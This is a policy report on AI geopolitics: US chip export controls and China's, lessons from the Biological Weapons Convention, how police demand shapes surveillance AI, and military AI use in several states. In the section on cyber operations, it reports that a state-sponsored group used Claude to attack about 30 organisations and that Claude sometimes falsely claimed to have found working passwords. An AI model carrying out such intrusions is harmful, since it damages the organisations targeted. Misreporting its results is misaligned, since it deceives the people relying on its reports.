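Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good practice. In his account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then take an interest. OpenAI has followed Anthropic's example at least once, by promising outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. But thezvi adds that neither company has fully kept the promise, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. A company also gives up much less by letting in a few evaluators than by losing six weeks of training.

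### Would China carry on at the same speed?

A longer American slowdown might slow Chinese companies as well. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines how large the lag would be if Chinese companies could not learn from American models. The top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates from past trends that this advantage alone should produce a lead of 13 months. It attributes the difference of about six months to distillation, which means training on the outputs of other models. If American companies held back new models for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

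The same figures show why restricting compute would set the United States back less than one might expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the lead. American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose roughly three months. These estimates are rough because evidence on distillation is scarce and the trend may not hold. Anthropic also says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them.

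ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China and still stay ahead. Lifland thinks that staying ahead is not enough, because nobody will know how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence for many years, which is longer than any American lead. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause soon and negotiate with China. They disagree mostly about how much time safety research needs. Neither assumes that China would continue at full speed.

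### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Unlike Google and Anthropic, a government can cancel the programme itself. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and other governments quickly agreed to a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. More than 180 states have joined.

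The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees, did much of the work, including research on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's role until 1992. The convention had no inspections that might have exposed the programme earlier.

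Both sides of the argument about AI can cite Nixon's decision. It is about the best example of a first move that others copied, at least on paper, and also of a rival that signed a ban and kept its weapons programme going. But the Soviet programme is not clear evidence of leakage. It existed before 1969, and it grew in the 1970s partly because Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders that new genetic techniques could produce better weapons. They might well have persuaded them even if the American programme had continued. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still running a secret programme. If so, American restraint could hardly have influenced them.

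Being deceived did the United States little harm. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's advisers considered biological weapons slow, unpredictable and of doubtful use in battle. They also worried that poorer countries might adopt them as a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons, so American research could have helped future enemies. Giving up a weapon is much easier for a government that doesn't expect to need it, and few defence ministries think of AI that way. A closer parallel would be an autonomous weapon that generals already distrust because it might attack their own side.

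### Keeping chips from China

Since 2022 the United States has put more effort into slowing China than into restraining itself. In October 2022 it introduced controls on exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts that the Biden administration later extended the controls to more technologies, changed the performance thresholds, and added many more Chinese companies to a restricted list. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce. That April the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but by November 2026 it was licensing sales of the more powerful H200.

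The controls left an obvious gap because Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, tried to close it on 16 November 2026 with a rule on remote access. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 Nvidia H100 or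 H200 chips. This is low, since companies train frontier models on many thousands of chips. Operators cannot get around the threshold by spreading a customer's work across linked data centres. The rule exempts systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says a data centre needs permission if it later starts providing this amount of compute to a Chinese company, and that exporters should treat a data centre's refusal to say who owns its customers as a warning sign. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. The US government thinks these countries carry a high risk of passing chips on to China.

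Smuggling is hard to measure, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the median is large compared with China's own production at the time. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. That figure is more than a year old, and Chinese output may have grown since. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was defending the policy, still thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

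If the controls work, the effect should appear first in compute and only later in the quality of models, and the figures roughly fit that pattern. American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones and a lead of about seven months. But the controls don't account for the whole compute gap, since American companies also invest far more money. The short lead doesn't prove that the controls have failed, because it might have been even shorter if Chinese companies had had unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

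### Leverage or self-reliance

The controls may be useful in negotiations even if they do not slow China very much. Beijing clearly wants them to stop. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law against companies in other countries. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for talks. President Xi Jinping then gave President Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". China might therefore accept limits on its own AI in return for looser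 controls. So far, though, Washington has tightened the controls without saying what limit would persuade it to loosen them.

A 2025 essay in the Cairo Review argues that the controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars that would have paid for research, and that they provoked China into restricting critical minerals and rare earths. They also did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from building advanced models. The essay does not show how it calculated the cost, but China did retaliate. Each government can hurt the other because the United States depends on Chinese minerals much as China depends on American chip designs.

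There is some evidence that the controls encourage Chinese self-reliance. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, even though it could buy the chip with a licence, because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. Each year of progress in that industry reduces what Washington can gain by offering to relax the controls. If China really is many years behind, the United States still has time to use them in negotiations.

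The Cairo Review also claims that the controls have blocked cooperation on AI safety and will go on doing so, which now looks too strong because the controls did not prevent the two countries from holding talks. Three days after the November rule, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times (2026), and Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Such statements are easy to make, and the controls could still make detailed talks harder.

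Chip controls are an imprecise way to redirect research. Unlike the separate restrictions on exports of surveillance equipment, they slow a hospital's language model as much as a censor's. The Cairo Review argues that no government would let its military or security agencies process sensitive data in a foreign data centre. If that is right, the new rule mainly affects commercial AI companies. A government that is short of chips can also give its police and army priority, in which case the controls would push Chinese research towards surveillance and military work.

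### China's own export controls

China has begun to build a similar system. On 16 October 2026, a month before the American rule, its commerce and science ministries proposed to restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the AI items include language models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. The licences would cover the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

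The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. It also called the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). ChinaTalk, in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), doubts that the list is only about safety, because in recent years China has used it mainly for technologies other countries depend on, such as rare earth processing. Both motives are plausible. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk says that no earlier revision required this and that the registrations will give Beijing the data to decide what to license.

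The draft would do little for now to stop Chinese AI from spreading. dpa-AFX's *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft doesn't cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and that it would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. Technology already in the public domain is exempt. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, but anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it.

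The proposal weakens the idea that Beijing will always put growth in AI ahead of control, though it does not limit what Chinese companies may develop or sell to Chinese police. Chinese developers have won users around the world by giving their models away, and the government is now preparing ways to restrict this. If it did so for the most capable models, it would remove one of the main ways a technology that one country has given up can return from abroad.

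## How does demand from police and security agencies steer AI research in China and elsewhere?

Police and security agencies support AI research with both money and data. A company that trains facial recognition software needs video of the same faces from many angles, and in China the police have far more of it than any business. In three studies, the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, with various co-authors, used Chinese government contracts and foreign trade deals to measure how this demand affects research. The studies cover the years up to 2021, before police had much use for language models.

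### What a company gains from police data

Working for the police could help a company's commercial products, because police video can also improve the software it sells to shops, or hold them back, because engineers busy with police work have less time for other customers. To find out which effect is larger, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, matched Chinese facial recognition companies to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies. In one, from 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. They measured each company's output by counting the software it had registered with the industry ministry, and trained a neural network to sort this software into commercial and government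 products.

The study compares companies that all won a police contract, but in places with different numbers of cameras. Comparing them with companies that have no police contracts would be misleading, because better companies win more contracts. The study counts a contract as rich in data if the local government had bought an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per resident. It then compares how output changed after the first contract for companies whose contract was rich in data and for the others. This method, called triple differences, removes fixed differences between companies and any benefit that comes with every police contract, such as money or prestige.

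Three years after a data-rich contract, companies had released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-poor contracts, a gain of 20% on their earlier output. They had also released 2.9 more government products. Even the companies with data-poor contracts released about 5.8 more commercial products than before, so extra data accounts for perhaps a quarter of the total gain. (The 5.8 is less reliable, since it lacks the comparison that makes the 1.9 convincing.)

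The two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts, which suggests that the data made the difference. The result also holds without Beijing and Shanghai, and without contracts in a company's home province, where political connections might matter most. But the study uses the number of cameras in the area because it has no data on how much video each company received. It counts products without measuring profits, and the neural network identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time.

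### Protests and police purchases

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines why police buy facial recognition and whether it works. It compares 9,267 protests, demands and threats, drawn from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020, with police purchases in each prefecture, the level of government below a province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations.

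Another factor, such as a fast-growing local economy, might cause both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the study uses the weather, because a thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but gives the police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition. Weather alone predicted little of the unrest, so the study combines it with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. When it uses only the unrest that this combination predicts, the effect on purchases is larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method would fail if the weather influenced purchases in some other way, such as by damaging local budgets, but adjusting for local income and government revenue changes the results little.

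The police also seem to use what they buy. They bought more cameras after unrest, and departments that had bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, with more of the new recruits in desk jobs.

It is harder to tell whether the software prevents protests, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The study therefore looks at weather that usually brings unrest, and checks whether it brought less in places where the police already had more AI. A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. Larger stocks of both AI and cameras reduced it by at least half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference.

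This is the least certain of the study's main results. It is only borderline statistically significant in some versions of the analysis, and places with a lot of police AI may also have harsher policing in general. Journalists may report fewer protests where the police watch more closely, so reported protests may have fallen more than actual protests. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest.

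In the study, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, within two years of a first contract from police in an area with above-median unrest, and some of these products were for commercial customers. These companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract was with another public body. That is a large effect, because hardly any of these companies export at all, but it is based on only 176 export deals.

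The study finds no sign that the contracts held back other facial recognition companies, but it cannot establish whether they drew researchers away from other kinds of AI. This is the biggest gap for anyone who wants to redirect research, because it leaves unclear what Chinese engineers would have built without police money. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), an early version of the data study, used a model of directed technical change and concluded that demand from surveillance states may promote growth by accident while distorting innovation.

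### Which governments buy Chinese systems

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which companies sold surveillance AI abroad. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table shows the average number of deals per buying country among the 100 largest economies.

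| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Because China exports so many kinds of goods, the study compares surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots and drones. After adjusting for distance and the size of economies, the study finds that China is about as likely as other exporters to sell those other goods to any given country. For surveillance AI, the likelihood is 47 percentage points higher than this comparison would predict. Relative to its sales of other advanced goods, China's sales of surveillance AI also lean towards autocracies and weak democracies by 22 percentage points, while American sales show no such lean.

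In a year when unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, though this estimate is also only borderline significant. Purchases did not rise before or after the unrest. The study finds no such pattern among mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest tended to have less free and fair elections by the end of the period. Beraja and colleagues think that governments moving towards tighter control both buy the software and weaken elections, and they don't argue that one causes the other. Countries that bought American systems during unrest had a similar decline, although that estimate is less precise. Only one of 21 heavy buyers of Chinese systems later became a consolidated democracy, compared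 with five of 23 lighter buyers, but these numbers are too small to prove much.

The data come mostly from company announcements, and companies may not disclose deals with customers who would embarrass them. American companies have more reason to hide such deals, which could exaggerate the contrast with China. But the main comparisons between China and the rest of the world look similar without the American deals.

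### How repression and innovation feed each other

Together, the studies suggest a loop in which a city's police buy facial recognition after protests, which makes later protests less likely and helps the government stay in power. The company uses the money and video it gets from the contract to develop more software. The police can buy some of this software the next time, while shops and foreign governments buy the rest, and some of those governments are facing protests of their own.

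Restraint abroad does little to stop this, because most of the demand behind the loop is domestic. The Chinese data contain about 160 police contracts for every export deal. Export deals may be much bigger, since the few with a published value had a median price of $22.5 million, but Chinese companies clearly have plenty of work at home. If every American company gave up facial recognition, the Chinese police would still worry about protests and have video to hand over. The Chinese work would hardly slow down, though leakage might also be close to zero.

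The estimates don't show that the loop speeds up by itself. They even imply that it can slow itself down, since police who buy software after protests have less reason to buy more if it works. Beraja and colleagues also say that China's political stability does not depend mainly on AI, and that its AI innovation does not come mainly from repression.

### What Chinese police and censors use

In 2024, after a string of violent attacks in public places, Public Security Minister Wang Xiaohong told police forces to upgrade their equipment and move to predictive policing, which tries to identify trouble before it happens. The Financial Times reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents to see what local authorities were buying, and The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises the results. The old network could identify people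 the police were already looking for, but it was bad at detecting other people's intentions. New cameras from Hikvision and Huawei contain vision and language models that raise an alert when a crowd forms or when someone on a bridge seems suicidal. Officers can also type in a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and get the matching clips.

Upgrading China's camera network is cheap compared with building it. Antena 3's *Algoritmul care te vede înainte să te miști* reports that the authorities in Yaodu set aside 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 cameras with video analysis, or about $760 per camera. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that the first generation of the network cost around 300 billion yuan, while the new tenders range from 1 million to 10 million yuan per district. Even if each of China's roughly 2,800 counties and districts spent 10 million yuan, the total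 would be less than a tenth of the original cost. American chip controls probably have very little effect on the upgrade, because much of the new software runs on chips inside the cameras or on small local computers.

*The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that some companies at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even core motivation. Such cameras can lead to arrests even if they don't work, and the claim about motivation is hard to believe. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions and found them an unreliable guide even to emotions.

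The best-documented predictive system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's police app and reverse-engineered it with help from a Berlin security company. Its 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, found that the app flagged people for investigation if they used too much electricity or avoided their own front door. Some of the rules were very simple, such as checking whether a car's driver was its registered owner. According to leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published later that year, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the detention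 camps.

So far, language models have mainly changed censorship. Older filters searched for banned words, so people could avoid them with puns and allusions. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked database of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. For *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested Chinese models with 200 politically sensitive images and found that the models censor pictures as well as text. They also found that police, courts and prisons use AI. In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told courts to build up AI assistance by 2025 but left verdicts to human judges.

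Chinese users have turned to American models for this work too. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to help develop a tool for monitoring social media. The tool seemed to run on Llama, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. That October OpenAI described another user who wanted help planning a system to warn police about travel by Uyghurs. Meta cannot cut off users of Llama the way OpenAI can close accounts, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

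### How the Chinese government justifies it

The official justification is public safety. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety. It also mentions disaster response and legal arbitration. Chinese authorities say the cameras help them respond to fires and floods and make roads safer. Some of this is surely true, but the fall in crime does not show that AI caused it. Homicides in large US cities also fell by about a fifth that year, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank.

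Chinese officials are also open about their political aims. The Ministry of State Security has warned that AI can mass-produce persuasive, human-sounding posts and so threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, according to Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. This fear gives the security agencies a reason to pay for more AI to detect such posts. Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report from the think tank RAND, says that the party relies increasingly on AI to manage threats to the regime, but that this may create new vulnerabilities. One might be the theft of police data. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be Shanghai police records on a billion people.

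### Surveillance AI in democracies

Democracies buy this technology too, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has become a major customer. In April 2025 it gave Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and keep track of cases. ICE agents also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs. According to an internal document that the news site 404 Media obtained, people cannot refuse a scan. In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion on top of its normal budget, to spend over four years, so its demand will probably grow.

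London's Metropolitan Police put cameras on vans in busy streets and compare passing faces with a watchlist. In the year to September 2025 they scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. The police counted only ten false alerts, but eight of them involved Black people. The system almost immediately deletes faces that don't match, so officers can't use it to trace someone's movements later, as Chinese police can with stored video. In January 2026 the British government announced plans to increase the number of these vans in England and Wales from 10 to 50.

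The Japanese company NEC supplies face-matching software to London's Metropolitan Police and, according to a US government inventory from January 2026, for the US immigration enforcement app Mobile Fortify. Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems in the trade data, with 124 deals to China's 158. One was Bosch's sale of security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. In 2020 an Israeli company announced that its technology had helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets.

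Western companies also helped build China's surveillance system. Amnesty International found in 2020 that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had sold facial recognition to the Shanghai police, and that the Swedish company Axis had supplied cameras for Chinese surveillance projects. In 2025 an Associated Press investigation reported that IBM and other American companies had sold Chinese police much of the technology for their early predictive systems. Western restraint might have slowed China down at that stage, but it would have less effect now that Chinese companies can supply nearly everything themselves.

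Some governments buy surveillance technology from several countries. Serbia installed Huawei cameras in Belgrade, and its police used tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite to break into the phones of journalists and activists, as Amnesty reported in 2024. Cellebrite later stopped some of its Serbian customers from using its products. Israel also buys foreign equipment. In 2023 Amnesty identified cameras from China's Hikvision and the Dutch company TKH in occupied East Jerusalem.

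### Chinese supply or worldwide demand?

In the trade data, about three-quarters of surveillance AI deals in autocracies and weak democracies were with sellers outside China, so Chinese supply does not appear to be the main problem. Mature democracies bought more than twice as many systems per country, though they are also richer and may use the systems differently.

There is also little sign that American restraint sent customers to China. Of the 23 American companies in the data, three (IBM, Microsoft and Google) announced limits on sales of this kind, starting with Microsoft in 2018. Beraja and colleagues repeated their analysis using only deals from before 2018 and found that China's exports already leaned towards autocracies, though less strongly. American exports, if anything, leaned more towards mature democracies than they did later. This evidence is weak because the repeated analysis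 leaves out more than half the deals, and the three companies may have had few such customers to lose.

Demand alone doesn't explain why governments facing unrest turned to China and not to the United States. Chinese companies may have better products for controlling protests, since they developed many of them for that purpose at home. Their products may also be cheaper, or Beijing may subsidise the sales. The study cannot separate these explanations, although it finds that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy. Countries with little AI investment of their own did buy more from China.

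Demand is probably the larger part of the problem, though China accounts for an unusually large share of the most worrying sales. If China stopped exporting, many buyers could buy from another country, though they might pay more or get a less suitable product. A government has much more control over its own police, because it decides what they buy and which companies get their data.

A government can also use its data to support other kinds of research. Beraja and colleagues suggest that health records and satellite images could stimulate commercial AI as police video has, and they mention a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon. A health service could redirect research without banning anything by giving companies controlled access to medical scans in return for diagnostic software. It would also have to protect its patients' privacy, whereas Chinese police departments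 have had little need to worry about privacy.

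## What military AI are China, the United States and other states building?

Most military AI in use today sorts information for officers or helps a drone hit a target that a person has picked. Some weapons can find and attack targets by themselves, but there is little reliable evidence of how often armies use them that way. Armies keep their best systems secret, and governments and arms companies have reasons to exaggerate what their weapons can do.

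### Planning, intelligence and cyber operations

Office work is probably the most common use. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site where soldiers and civilian staff can use commercial language models. It is also spending heavily on the data behind such tools. In July 2026 the consultancy Accenture won an $821 million order for work on the Pentagon's War Data Platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. (The headline refers to President Trump's September order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence".)

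American officers already have the Maven Smart System for intelligence analysis. The Pentagon now wants AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, to do more of the work between spotting something and responding to it. In June 2026 it announced that it would field a network of agents to help manage battles and choose targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. There is little public evidence yet of how well this works.

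States already use AI in cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes falsely reported finding working passwords. The hackers did not need an equally good Chinese model because they used an American commercial one.

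### Choosing targets

The most detailed account of AI picking out people to attack comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would be some 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list.

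The Israeli military said it did not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender was only a database that helped analysts compare intelligence sources. Outsiders can't easily check what anonymous officers say. In both accounts, a person approved each target, but the accounts differ on how much that person really decided. A promise to keep a "human in the loop" therefore means little unless we know roughly how much time and information the human has.

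### Drones and swarms

Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A pilot steers most of these drones by video, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of AI. AI usually takes over only at the end of the flight, after the pilot marks a target on the screen. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

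Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If so, Ukraine needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Neither army would give that up easily, and jamming gives both a reason to automate earlier parts of the flight too. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer on a Chinese circuit board. Ukraine is not a neutral source on Russian weapons, and even if the V2U can select targets, it may do so badly.

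Swarms of drones that coordinate with each other are in use on a small scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes. Large swarms that fight without people choosing the targets are still mostly at the planning stage.

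Smaller military powers have this technology too. In 2021, UN experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had hunted retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons that included the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a drone that could attack without a data link to its operator. The report does not establish that the drones were choosing their own targets at the time or that they killed anyone, though newspapers called it the first time an autonomous weapon had killed people. The manufacturer, STM, said an operator has to approve an attack. By about 2010, South Korea was testing sentry guns near its northern border that could detect intruders. Accounts differ on whether those guns could fire by themselves, though officials said a soldier would decide whether to fire.

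The evidence from current wars suggests that people still select most targets. Jamming weakens their control over drones, and those working in an office can have less control when they have many targets to review.

### Nuclear warning and command

There is no public evidence that any state lets AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, though a state that did would probably keep it secret. The Soviet Union automated part of the launch process in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system built to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders, but it left the last step to officers in a bunker. AI could help warning centres interpret data from satellites and radars. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would support nuclear decisions but should never make them.

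### What the Chinese army is buying

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describes its modernisation in three stages: mechanised warfare with tanks and aircraft, "informatized" warfare with networks and precision weapons, and "intelligentized" warfare with AI throughout. In the last stage, the side whose machines help it understand the battle and decide faster should have the advantage. Stokes (2024) told a US commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that Beijing considers these stages necessary to keep pace with changes in warfare.

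The PLA's procurement records are better evidence than its doctrine of what it is trying to get. Much of the research on these records comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted AI for every domain of warfare, and its requests included software to advise commanders, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. According to The Decoder, it also asked for systems to identify the political views of foreign populations, predict unrest and manipulate opinion. These systems resemble the ones Chinese police and censors use at home.

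A request for a system does not mean anyone has built it. Many of the requests had short deadlines, which suggests that the PLA is testing cheap prototypes and expects some to fail. *China's Military AI Wish List* recommends watching for early signs that the PLA is putting the systems into operation.

Contract awards are one step closer to real equipment. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. The awards went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that reported no state ownership. Yet 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutes with ties to the defence industry.

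These findings are consistent because the nontraditional vendors won only about three contracts each, or 764 in all. If each notice named a single winner, the state companies and research institutes among the 338 averaged about ten each. An earlier CSET study of contracts from 2020 found that most of the PLA's 273 AI suppliers were private companies founded after 2010. Private companies are the larger group, but the old defence industry still seems more important to the PLA.

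Military-civil fusion is China's official policy of getting civilian companies and universities to work for the armed forces. Subsidies and tax breaks encourage companies to adapt their products for the PLA. A group of universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, which includes Beihang University in Beijing, has done military research for decades. Many private suppliers also depend on civilian customers. This makes it hard for outsiders to know which companies to target, or to cut off military research without harming ordinary companies.

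All these studies leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most advanced weapons. They also count a small software order the same as a large contract. In the 2020 records, command systems and automated targeting software were the least common of seven categories, and most seemed designed to help people make decisions. The records also included drone swarms, which could overwhelm air defences in a war over Taiwan. They showed no focus on autonomous weapons that kill people or on automated nuclear launch, but one would not expect public tenders to include either.

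### Open-weight models in the Chinese army

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the PLA had adapted Llama, a model made by the American company Meta, into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them in China.

DeepSeek's models then became the usual choice. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms company Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. This is the developers' own claim about speed, and it doesn't show how good the assessments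 were.

CSET also found evidence that the PLA was seeking advanced chips designed in the United States and using language models trained on American chips. It concludes that looser export controls would help the PLA. Controls on rented chips could also affect the PLA, despite the Cairo Review's doubts, because the PLA can download a model that a civilian company trained in a foreign data centre. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so controls would affect the quality of future models more than the PLA's use of existing ones.

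### American strategy and spending

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to become "AI-first". The strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, describes military AI as a race and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The department wants to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and a new board can waive internal rules that cause delays. Swarm Forge, one of seven projects meant to set the pace, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting.

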